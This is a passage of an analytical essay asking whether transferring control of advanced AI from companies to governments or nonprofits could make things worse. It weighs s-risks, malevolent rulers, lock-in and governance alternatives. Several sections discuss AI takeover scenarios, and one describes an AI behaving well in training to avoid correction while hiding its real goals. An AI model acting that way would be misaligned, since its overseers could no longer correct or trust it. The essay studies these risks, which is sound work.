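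A defender of step 1 could instead argue that outcomes worse than extinction are too improbable to matter. Sotala and Gloor discuss several reasons for this view. Bostrom once argued that a civilisation able to colonise space could probably also make its people's lives worth living. People want the future to go well for themselves or for others, and hardly anyone wants it to go badly for its own sake. Much cruelty is also a by-product of convenience. Factory farms, for example, exist because they produce meat cheaply, and cheaper meat grown from cells could end them. Carl Shulman adds that if future civilisations build computers designed to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible, even a slight preference for pleasure could make happiness outweigh suffering.

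These are good reasons to expect more happiness than suffering, but they allow for many exceptions. Sotala and Gloor reply that having the means to make lives good doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. In 2017 about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Better ships enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. A future civilisation might also create suffering on purpose, to blackmail others who want to prevent it.

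Even if such outcomes are very unlikely, we can't ignore them for that reason alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. How severe these outcomes would be depends on moral views that people disagree about, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that nobody can measure such a loss without making explicit choices about values.

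"Nothing worse than extinction is likely" is therefore a more reasonable premise than "nothing worse than extinction is possible", but it is also weaker, and the argument no longer works in the same way. Suppose that a handover would reduce the chance of extinction from 50% to 45% but raise the chance of a hellish future from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that the future is otherwise good. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, whether the handover improves the expected outcome depends on how bad the hellish future is.

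| Value of the hellish future | Expected value without the handover | Expected value with the handover |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| −2,400 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| −10,000 | 39.9 | 24.7 |

Two people can agree on all the probabilities, including a 99.7% chance that the new controller won't bring about anything worse than extinction, and still have reason to make different choices about the handover. The one who thinks a hellish future is as bad as a good future is good should accept it, while the one who thinks a hellish future is a hundred times as bad should refuse.

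## Whether people in control could do worse than an uncontrolled AI

Step 2 of the argument, that no result of a handover would be worse than the baseline, is easiest to defend when the baseline is a misaligned AI. Suppose the companies are certain to lose control of a superintelligence, which then kills everyone. A government or nonprofit that kept control of its own AI would at least leave people alive.

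To refute step 2 in this case, a critic has to describe outcomes of human control that are worse than those the AI would cause. Showing that some futures are worse than extinction isn't enough, because a misaligned AI might cause those too.

### Suffering as an aim and as a side effect

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, divides the ways AI could cause enormous suffering into three types:

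- Controlled AI gone bad: the makers give the AI exactly the goals they intended, and the goals are bad.
- Near misses: the makers know the risks and try to get the goals right, but they make a mistake.
- Uncontrolled AI: the AI takes over with goals that nobody intended it to have, or at least not for that purpose.

An uncontrolled AI would not necessarily leave a painless universe behind. Gloor thinks it might fight wars with AIs from other civilisations, in addition to creating the suffering worker programs and conscious simulations that he later discussed with Sotala. The amount of suffering would depend partly on the AI's goal. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have to divert resources from paperclips to run a simulation. One whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip would have little other use for the rest of the universe, so it could run far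 more simulations.

In all these cases the suffering is a side effect. People who control an AI could make suffering the aim, as in Gloor's example of religious fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. They could also cause bad outcomes without being cruel. They might care only about humans and ignore the pain of digital minds, or they might give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a thousand enjoyed hurting others, eight million sadists would each have their own territory.

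### Almost the right goals

In a near miss, the AI's goals concern people but get something important wrong. Gloor imagines an AI whose goals describe humanlike beings and the conditions that are supposed to be good for them. A programming error makes those conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. In a similar example from Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the designers ask for vast numbers of simulated human lives. The AI leaves out detail to save computing power, and the simulated people develop mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that make no sense to them.

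Tomasik puts this risk near zero for an AI with completely random goals, because the things it might pursue, such as paperclips, are so unlike human beings. The risk is also lower for an AI that people fully control, since they should notice the problem and fix it. It may be highest when safety research is good enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not good enough to let anyone correct it afterwards. Gloor also thinks near misses may cause more suffering than uncontrolled AI.

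This is a problem for step 2 because a near miss requires no bad intentions. Suppose the companies would certainly build an AI with random goals, and a more careful controller would get the goals nearly or entirely right. The careful controller would then be more likely to produce a good future, but also more likely to produce a hell.

A related argument concerns futures that are merely worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that small errors in an AI's values could destroy almost everything worthwhile. An AI with no concept of boredom, for example, might replay one perfect experience forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to most people, whose values also differ from one another's. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with an endlessly repeated perfect experience. If Yudkowsky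 is right about how fragile value is, giving one of them control of the universe might be no better than giving it to a machine. But a worthless future is only as bad as extinction, while a near miss can be worse because it contains minds that suffer.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a near miss is. The examples assume an AI that pursues one fixed goal as far as it can, which Tomasik considers almost certainly too simple. But they still describe something that could happen, and that is enough for an objection to "can't be worse".

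### Cruelty, punishment and threats

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider what would happen if a malevolent person controlled advanced AI. By "malevolent" they mean someone with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao fit this definition. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. After a group of people plotted to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

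Every dictator so far has eventually died or lost power. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and a technology that made him immortal by copying his mind into a computer. If he ruled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. An AI with an alien goal might destroy humanity faster than any dictator could, but it would have no reason to keep its victims alive to hurt them.

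People who aren't sadists can also want others to suffer because they believe it is just. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey that asked 1,084 people about eternal punishment. Some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents gave all three of these answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

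One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. But agreeing with a statement in a survey has no consequences, and many of these respondents might refuse to act on it if they had the chance. If the sample was evenly spread, it included about 180 people per country, so each percentage could easily be off by about five points. Even a much smaller share would still mean that millions of people hold this view, and a single ruler who held it would be enough to carry it out.

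*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and lists fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities in that period. The paper describes many of these classifications as uncertain, and most of the events also had other causes, such as economic chaos or rivalry for power. The figures are better evidence that fanatics with power kill on a huge scale than that fanatics are likely to gain control of AI.

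Advanced AI could also make a fanatical creed permanent. Even a superintelligent adviser might not make a fanatical ruler wiser over time, because, as *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out, fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them. The paper quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagines a believer building an AI to promote his religion, "not to help me question it or revise it or make it better". An AI that did exactly what he wanted would protect the creed from every later doubt, including his own.

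Rival powers could cause suffering that neither wants. Suppose each controls a superintelligence, and one threatens to create millions of tortured minds unless the other surrenders. The threat works only if the other believes it, so the first power might program its AI to carry it out automatically. If the second has already committed to never giving in, the AI will create the tortured minds. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders would be more willing to make such threats, and that AI systems might inherit this tendency. Fanatics would also increase the danger because they tend to see compromise as betrayal.

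Misaligned AIs could also threaten people or each other. But an AI that had killed everyone and met no rivals would have nobody to threaten, while a world divided between human powers would have several parties who could be threatened because they care what happens to people.

### Tomasik's comparison of human-inspired and rogue AI

Even given these dangers, it is unclear which kind of future would contain more suffering on average. Tomasik tries to compare the two using figures he describes as made up. His "rogue AI" is uncontrolled, and his "human-inspired AI" has goals that come from human values. The units are arbitrary, and negative numbers represent suffering. The totals below are sums of his entries.

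| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that suffer while working for the AI | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to create more physical universe | −100 | −70 |
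| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects less suffering from experiments in the human-inspired future because humans have empathy. People are also more sadistic than most AIs would be, but sadists account for only 15 units. The largest entry comes from things people might enjoy without thinking about the victims, such as violent video games with conscious monsters.

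The totals are too close to support a ranking. Raising the +50 to +70 would make the human-inspired future the better one. Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars" and may omit something that outweighs everything in it. The analysis also leaves out happiness, which most people would want to count. But the comparison gives someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering a reason to doubt that human control must be an improvement, even if the humans in charge are fairly ordinary.

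### Davidson on human and AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI seizing control of the world with a person or small group using AI to do so. Davidson calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson first compares a future AI with a randomly chosen human. He expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better because of how each acquired its character. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards the subtler kinds of selfishness, since nobody can read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers, however, can monitor a system throughout its training and reward it for honesty and kindness. He thinks current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

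Neither a random human nor a random AI is likely to take over the world, so the comparison should be between the people who would seize power and the AIs that would. If an AI has taken over, its developers must have failed to control it, and they may also have failed to give it good values.

Even if the average AI has better values than the average person, the AIs that would seize power could have worse values than the people who would. Suppose that people's values range evenly from −30 to 30 on some moral scale, and that AIs' values range evenly from −80 to 100, because we know much less about what they will be. The average person scores 0 and the average AI 10. If only those below −20 would seize power, the people who would do so average −25 and the AIs −50. These figures are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with the same structure.

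He then argues that the graph is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect other people's freedom, property and laws, and less on what they want in the long run. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that an AI had not learned to accept human correction, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. It might want much the same things as people but refuse to let them stop it. On balance, Davidson still thinks that an AI looks worse if we assume it has taken over.

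Davidson also gives reasons to expect worse from a human than from an AI. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects someone who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to score highly on the "dark triad", the traits on Althaus and Baumann's list other than sadism. Humans are also more likely to be sadistic or vengeful than an AI, whose developers would try not to encourage either trait. Davidson gives competence a lot of weight too. An AI capable of taking over would have to be extremely intelligent, so it would avoid disastrous mistakes, for instance in handling threats. A human ruler could do equally well by following an AI's advice, but might ignore it.

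Davidson concedes that he may be extrapolating too far from today's polite chatbots. Developers will probably train future systems largely on automated tasks, such as programming and games, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might waste much of the future. He still expects it would create a good deal that people value, and overall he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

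However, Davidson compares takeovers, and a handover to an elected government or a charity need not lead to one. His argument counts against a handover only to the extent that the new controller, or someone who later captures it, might rule the world alone. That possibility is enough for the case against step 2.

### Replies on LessWrong

Davidson also posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum known for debates about AI risk. One reader observed that many people were reading "might be worse" in the title as "will be worse in expectation". After reading Davidson's arguments, the same reader believed that human takeover would be better in expectation, but with significant uncertainty.

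If people in control of advanced AI could do worse than an uncontrolled AI, then "it can't get worse" is false. Supporters of giving nonprofits or governments control can accept this, deny that a human takeover would be worse on average, and argue that human control is a gamble worth taking.

Several replies concerned how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even an AI that escaped control would probably have learned mostly good values, and Davidson could be right. If it is hard, a capable AI would behave well during training whatever its real goals were, because doing so would earn rewards and avoid correction. Its good behavior would then be little evidence of what it would do with unlimited power. One commenter thought Davidson's view might hold for systems trained mainly on human text with a little feedback, but expected developers to rely increasingly on training that rewards results.

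Others argued that an AI takeover is far more likely than human control to end in extinction, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. A critic replied that past conquerors all needed other people, as Hitler needed followers, but a ruler who could replace everyone with machines might keep very few humans alive. The first commenter answered that most of what people want, including admiration and even fear, involves other people, and that a terrible regime, unlike extinction, leaves a chance of change. Rulers' desire for other people is a good reason to expect humanity to survive, but life under such a ruler could still be worse than death.

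Some readers also thought that a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because rulers grow old and sometimes change their minds. But a ruler with a superintelligence could ask it for ways to prevent both, so the advantage is greatest if the ruler doesn't use the technology fully, and no one can count on that.

### Whether abundance would make rulers kind

Optimists about human control reply more generally that rulers have usually hurt people because they needed money or labour or feared being overthrown. Someone who controlled a superintelligence would have more wealth than they could use and no rivals to fear. Davidson accepts this point and thinks even a very selfish person might behave better once securely in power.

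Such a ruler would also give up almost nothing by being kind. A ruler of ten million galaxies could give away a thousandth of them and provide everyone else with ten thousand galaxies. The ruler wouldn't need to work out how to help people, because they could tell the AI to make people's lives better and choose among its suggestions. On this view, a ruler doesn't have to be good to produce a good future. Their wish to help only has to be slightly stronger than their wish to harm, and people who want harm more than help are rare. One forum commenter, who would not trust a certain AI company's chief executive with even a small sum of money, still guessed that the executive would produce a very good future as emperor for eternity.

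Much of this reply is plausible. Carlsmith also thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips. The reply gives defenders of a handover a reason to expect that most human rulers would be better than extinction.

But Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that malevolent traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because people with these traits often crave power and may be better at getting it. If one person in a hundred is a sadist, and sadists are ten times as likely as others to end up in charge, the chance that the ruler is a sadist is about 9%. The most dangerous candidates would also be good at hiding what they are like. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

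The evidence for this selection effect is limited. Psychologists can't examine dead dictators, and historians may find more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good. Althaus and Baumann raise this problem and name autocratic rulers who used their power relatively well, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev. The risk is hard to quantify, but treating it as zero would be hard to justify.

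Ideology is a bigger problem for the optimists, because abundance leads people to be kind only if they want to be. A fanatic who believes that sinners deserve to burn forever would not help them even if doing so took few resources, and abundance would also make it easier to punish them. The more powerful the technology, the more the future depends on what its controller ultimately wants, and a small preference for harm could have effects as large as a small preference for help.

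David Althaus suggests that abundance could make fanaticism more important. Most political disputes today are about means, such as how to create jobs or lower prices. If everyone had plenty, the remaining disagreements would be about ultimate values, on which fanatics would not compromise. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts fanatics with rulers who are only selfish. A selfish ruler doesn't care whether others suffer, so someone who does care could pay them to use slightly less efficient methods that cause less pain. A ruler who thinks the pain is good would demand much more or refuse to bargain at all.

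Selfish people may not behave well either, even when kindness requires little sacrifice. In a discussion of that post, one commenter pointed out that new technology has often made cruelty more profitable, as factory farming did. Future technology might make it easy to be kind to animals but tempting to mistreat something else. For instance, if painful training were the best way to make AIs obedient, a ruler with no ill will towards anyone might still use it on billions of them.

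These dangers apply to the heads of companies too. Althaus and Baumann would screen both chief executives and heads of government for malevolent traits. A founder who controlled a superintelligence could turn out to be a sadist or a fanatic, and a company's engineers could produce a near miss as easily as a government's. Step 2 is false even in the case most favorable to it, because some results of a handover would be worse than extinction by a misaligned AI. But that is no reason to leave the companies in control, since they pose the same dangers.

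## What the new controller is compared with, and whether the choice can be undone

So far, the baseline has been continued control by the companies. But companies can keep control under very different conditions, and governments could also stop everyone from building superintelligence. The choice of baseline affects step 1 of the argument. It also affects step 3, that the handover has no other downside, because a handover that rules out a better arrangement loses the benefits of that arrangement.

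### Alternatives to a handover

Without a handover, the companies might keep racing with little oversight, or they might work under strict regulation. Several projects might also hold one another in check, or governments might agree to halt the development of superintelligence. A government project that would do better than racing companies could still do worse than regulated ones. If a race is worth 10, a government project 25 and regulated companies 40, the handover is better than the race but still a mistake wherever regulation is possible.

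"Either the companies run advanced AI or the government does" is therefore a false dilemma, because it treats two options as the only ones. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* disputes the related assumption that the present course of AI is inevitable. Someone who distrusts the companies but assumes that somebody will soon build superintelligence has accepted much of the companies' own story.

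In the alternative Aguirre describes, governments would track the computing power used for AI and set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of AGI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had taken care. Companies could still make money from less dangerous AI tools. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips.

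*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures and rates the dangers in each. In the first, "light-touch" future, companies develop AI with limited government intervention, much as they did in 2025. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In the third, countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. In the fourth, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them until researchers have good reason to think resuming is safe.

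| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The national project does better than the light-touch future on misuse, partly because dangerous models would spread less widely. It does worse on war and lock-in. The two tie on loss of control, so someone whose main fear is misaligned AI would gain nothing from this handover. The halt and the threat of sabotage are each at least as good as the national project in every column.

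These ratings are judgements without probabilities. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and favour a halt, though they list the difficulty of achieving one among its drawbacks. The low ratings matter little if countries never achieve a halt. A halt would need governments too, but it would leave nobody in command of a superintelligence.

Few people get to choose among futures like these, so the baseline for an actual decision about a handover is a forecast. Suppose someone gives racing companies a 60% chance, regulated companies 30% and a halt 10%. With the values above, and 70 for a halt, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 25, the same as for the government project. The forecast also has to allow for arrangements that change over time. Barnett and Scher doubt that the light-touch arrangement can last, because they expect governments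 to get more involved as AI becomes more important to armies and economies.

### The nirvana fallacy

If a worldwide halt has no chance of happening, its merits are not an objection to a handover. Objecting to a handover on those grounds is the kind of mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana approach" in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He was criticising colleagues who compared an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concluded from the gap that the existing one was inefficient. He contrasts this with a comparison of "alternative real institutional arrangements", in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021).

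*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) applies Demsetz's criticism to AI policy. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, and an advocate of a handover could commit any of them.

The first is the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, and that the government or another nonprofit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that whether such a body would do better "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". People who say "it can't get worse" also judge the replacement by looking only at what it would replace, though they usually don't idealize governments and so don't commit the nirvana fallacy in its pure form.

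The second fallacy, the free lunch, resembles step 3. Arrow regretted that people could not buy certain financial options to protect themselves against risk. Demsetz suggested that those options might be missing because selling them would cost more than the protection was worth. A handover also has downsides that are easy to leave out. For instance, Barnett and Scher list a possible arms race among the drawbacks of an American government project.

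The third is the idea that people could be different. A plan relies on this idea if it works only when officials never want more power, or when a nonprofit's board never gives in to its donors. A plan has to work with the kind of people who will actually be in charge.

Zhang thinks that many proposals for AI regulation dwell on the failings of companies and ignore those of governments, which often lack technical expertise and react slowly, though the essay doesn't claim to refute any particular proposal. It also claims that companies under enough competitive pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. That may be true of faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but customers can't respond to an AI-enabled coup by switching to a competitor. Zhang gives little evidence that market pressure would prevent disasters of that kind, so the essay comes close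 to ignoring the failings of companies, much as it says the proposals ignore those of governments.

A related error is to compare the worst that one controller might do with what another typically does. A supporter of a handover might compare extinction caused by the companies with a national laboratory operating normally. An opponent might compare a firm that sells chatbots with Stalin in control of an obedient superintelligence. Suppose both controllers have a 95% chance of an outcome worth 20 and a 5% chance of one worth −100. Both then have an expected value of 14, so neither is better. But the supporter's comparison makes the handover look like a gain of 120, and the opponent's like a loss of 120.

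### When doom is almost certain

Comparisons like these may seem pointless to someone who thinks the companies will almost certainly kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds roughly that view, wrote on 1 April 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with more dignity. The date made some readers wonder whether he was joking, but the reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* notes that he had said much the same on other days.

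Yudkowsky described a very similar way of reasoning, though he was not discussing whether nonprofits or governments should control AI. He imagines a questioner who has a clever plan for saving the world and hears strong arguments that it won't work. The questioner asks whether to go ahead as if it will, since everyone is dead anyway if those arguments are right. Yudkowsky answers no, for several reasons.

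People who reason this way seldom stop at a single unlikely assumption. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume it away too. An advocate of a handover might assume that the government will act in time, that it will hire the right people and that it will stop if its own researchers find a danger. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%.

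Yudkowsky also thinks desperate plans usually do harm. Their inventors dismiss objections by saying we are doomed otherwise, so nobody fixes the faults. The plans also take people and money from work that could make use of unexpected good news, and they may not address the cause of the danger. He expected that if two of the leading AI companies stopped, a third would destroy the world about a year later. On that view, a government that took over one company would achieve little unless it could also stop the others.

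His measure of dignity shows why things can get worse even when doom is nearly certain. He measures dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance from 1% to about 2% doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to about 67%, so the two count equally. Halving a very small chance loses as much dignity as doubling it gains, and any chance above zero can get smaller.

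Someone who counts expected lives will value the two improvements differently, but will still find that things can get worse. If a handover cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0.5%, it would add 40 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

None of this rules out a handover that would raise the odds. *Don't die with dignity* compares the situation to a card game in which a player who is far behind keeps watching for the few cards that could still win. A defender could say that government control is one of those cards. But the player still has to work out which move leaves the most ways to win, and can't do that just from knowing they are losing.

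Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, did not conclude that just any other controller would be acceptable. MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Barnett and Scher, of its governance team, think the default course is likely to end in catastrophe, but they also consider an American national project unacceptably dangerous.

### What a permanent choice costs

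A handover that improves things today can still be a mistake if nobody can reverse it, because something better may come along later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

In an invented example with two periods, the present arrangement is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is an even chance that a controller worth 100 will replace it, and otherwise it is worth 20 again. A new controller available today is worth 30 in each period.

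| Choice | This period | Next period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present arrangement | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Hand over permanently | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Hand over, with the same chance of a later replacement | 30 | 65 | 95 |

The permanent handover gains 10 today and loses 30 later, so it is worse overall by 20. The last row shows that the problem is its permanence, because the handover would be the best choice if people could still replace the new controller. Making it permanent lowers its value from 95 to 60, a loss that step 3 leaves out.

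The loss grows if the second period represents a long future. If there are ten later periods and they all turn out like the first of them, the present arrangement is worth 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 and the permanent controller is worth 330.

In the two-period version, the permanent handover is the better choice if the chance of a better replacement is below 25%, or if the new controller is worth more than 40 in each period. Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose the companies cause a disaster worth −60, instead of carrying on at 20, if nobody replaces them. Keeping the present arrangement is then worth only 20 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 40, so the permanent handover is better. A company could also use its AI to make its own control permanent, so refusing the handover doesn't guarantee a later choice. Anyone who appeals to option value has to show that the present arrangement keeps the options open.

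### How advanced AI could make a controller permanent

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make permanent institutions possible for the first time. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. If the AI's makers also solved alignment, an institution using it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

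Founders have always struggled to pass on exactly what they wanted. A constitution covers only some cases, and later readers disagree about the rest. With advanced AI, an institution could store entire minds that understood its founders' aims and consult them about each new case. It could also keep many copies of each mind's data and use the majority version wherever the copies differed. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given position, a majority of three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

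The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, but its AI systems could share its goals from the start. It could test them in thousands of simulated crises and often reset them to a state it trusted. If it suspected that their values had drifted, it could have an unused copy of the original system evaluate them. A very cautious institution could even forbid any line of thought that might change its values.

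Many of the things that brought down past regimes would then matter less. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Soldiers and police have often joined coups or let them happen, but loyal machines would do neither. AI systems also need not die, but this may matter less than it seems. Forethought's paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

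The paper claims that such permanence is feasible but says little about how likely it is. Its strongest case also concerns an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as one that most of the world's powers had agreed to set up. A nonprofit or government would not gain that kind of dominance just by taking over an AI company. Holden Karnofsky has called lock-in a weak point in his case for the importance of this century, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's paper gives much more detail but acknowledges that it can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift.

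A handover that everyone considered temporary could also become permanent gradually, without anyone ever voting for that. The institution might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries.

Some permanence might be good. Forethought's paper suggests that people might want to guarantee basic human rights permanently while leaving other matters open to democratic votes. An advocate of a handover could similarly seek a permanent guarantee that voters can remove the controller. Aguirre thinks that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build AI more powerful and independent than tools, because the decision is irreversible.

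### What followed the fall of autocracies

People living under a dictator often think that any change would be an improvement. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) has data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, including what replaced those that fell.

They define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which groups' interests the leadership represents and whether those groups can restrain the leader. A regime is autocratic if, for instance, its leader took power without a reasonably fair, competitive election, or won one and then restricted competition in later ones. It ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different regime replaces it, or when the rulers themselves change the rules about who can lead.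 The regime in Egypt continued when Hosni Mubarak succeeded the murdered Anwar Sadat, because the same group stayed in power. In Iran, the clergy replaced the Shah in 1979, which ended one autocracy and began another.

Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or invasions gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Democracy became a more common result after 1990.

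Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other causes. Countries where rulers give up power peacefully may have been more likely to become democratic anyway. The figures don't measure how often things got worse, because a new autocracy may treat people better or worse than the old one. But they show that getting rid of a bad ruler often fails to produce a good system of government.

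This is weak evidence about AI. A company is not much like a dictatorship, because it has competitors and must obey the law. In a handover, people would usually know in advance who was taking over, but the crowds in Tehran did not. These figures give little reason to think that a government should buy an AI company instead of seizing it.

The AI case is more worrying because a controller that used advanced AI to stay in power might never give its subjects a chance of democracy. The median autocratic regime in the data lasted 14 years, so a country that replaced one dictatorship with another often had a further chance within a generation.

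## What nonprofit control rules out and what it leaves possible

Many people who distrust AI companies blame the profit motive, so a nonprofit is an obvious alternative. It has no owners to pay, which removes one reason to release a dangerous system early. Other motives remain, and OpenAI's history is the best evidence of how a nonprofit handles them while building advanced AI.

### What makes an organisation a nonprofit

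A nonprofit may charge for its services, pay good salaries and take in more money than it spends. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann (1980) defined a nonprofit as an organization that may not distribute this surplus to the people who control it, such as its directors or officers, and has to spend it on its purpose. He called this rule the nondistribution constraint.

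Hansmann used the ban on distributing profits to explain why people prefer nonprofits for some services. Someone buying shoes can inspect them first, but someone who pays an organisation to feed hungry people abroad never sees whether the food arrives. An owner could deliver less food and keep the money saved. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit's managers can't legally keep that money, so they have less reason to cheat and donors can trust them more.

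Safety testing is similar, because outsiders can't easily check how thoroughly a developer tested a model or whether someone hid instructions in it. But other scholars doubt that contract-failure theory applies widely. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that donors and customers need different things from a nonprofit, and that contract failure helps to explain only the organisations that serve donors. Most people whom advanced AI could harm are neither. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing only what each kind of manager personally gains by cheating, since a manager with little to gain may also have little to lose.

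The constraint is also limited to money. It does not prohibit a director from using a nonprofit's AI to seize power or punish sinners, because neither involves distributing profits.

### What the nonprofit form does not settle

Two nonprofits can obey the same constraint and behave very differently, because the constraint leaves several things open:

- The board's values and competence: OpenAI (2026) describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". People who disagree about almost everything could sincerely claim to be serving that mission, and a board that understands it well may still misjudge a technical risk.
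- Who can remove the board: shareholders can usually vote out a company's directors, but many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. A state attorney general can sue over the misuse of charitable assets, which is a slow remedy for bad judgement.
- Dependence on others: a nonprofit needs donors or investors, skilled staff and computing power, and any of these can be withheld. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and $110 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell the computing power and chips that AI developers need.
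- Competition: rivals keep working when a nonprofit slows down. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 and described the competitive cost as real, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. Altman has also told his staff that OpenAI can't currently afford to cede ground to rivals, according to an account in The Information relayed by Inc. Russia.

### Deaths in nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

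Hospitals are a good place to test Hansmann's idea because patients can rarely judge the quality of their own treatment. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates* (Devereaux, Choi and colleagues, 2002) pooled American research on deaths in private for-profit and private nonprofit hospitals. The research included 14 sets of results from 12 studies, according to *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (Ferguson, 2002), and covered 38 million patients, according to *U.S. For-Profit Hospitals Show Higher Mortality Rates* (DellaContrada, 2002).

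In the meta-analysis, patients in for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death than patients in nonprofit ones (relative risk 1.020, 95% confidence interval 1.003 to 1.038). If 50 of every 1,000 patients died in nonprofit hospitals, about 51 would die in for-profit ones. A separate study of births found a larger difference, with a relative risk of 1.095.

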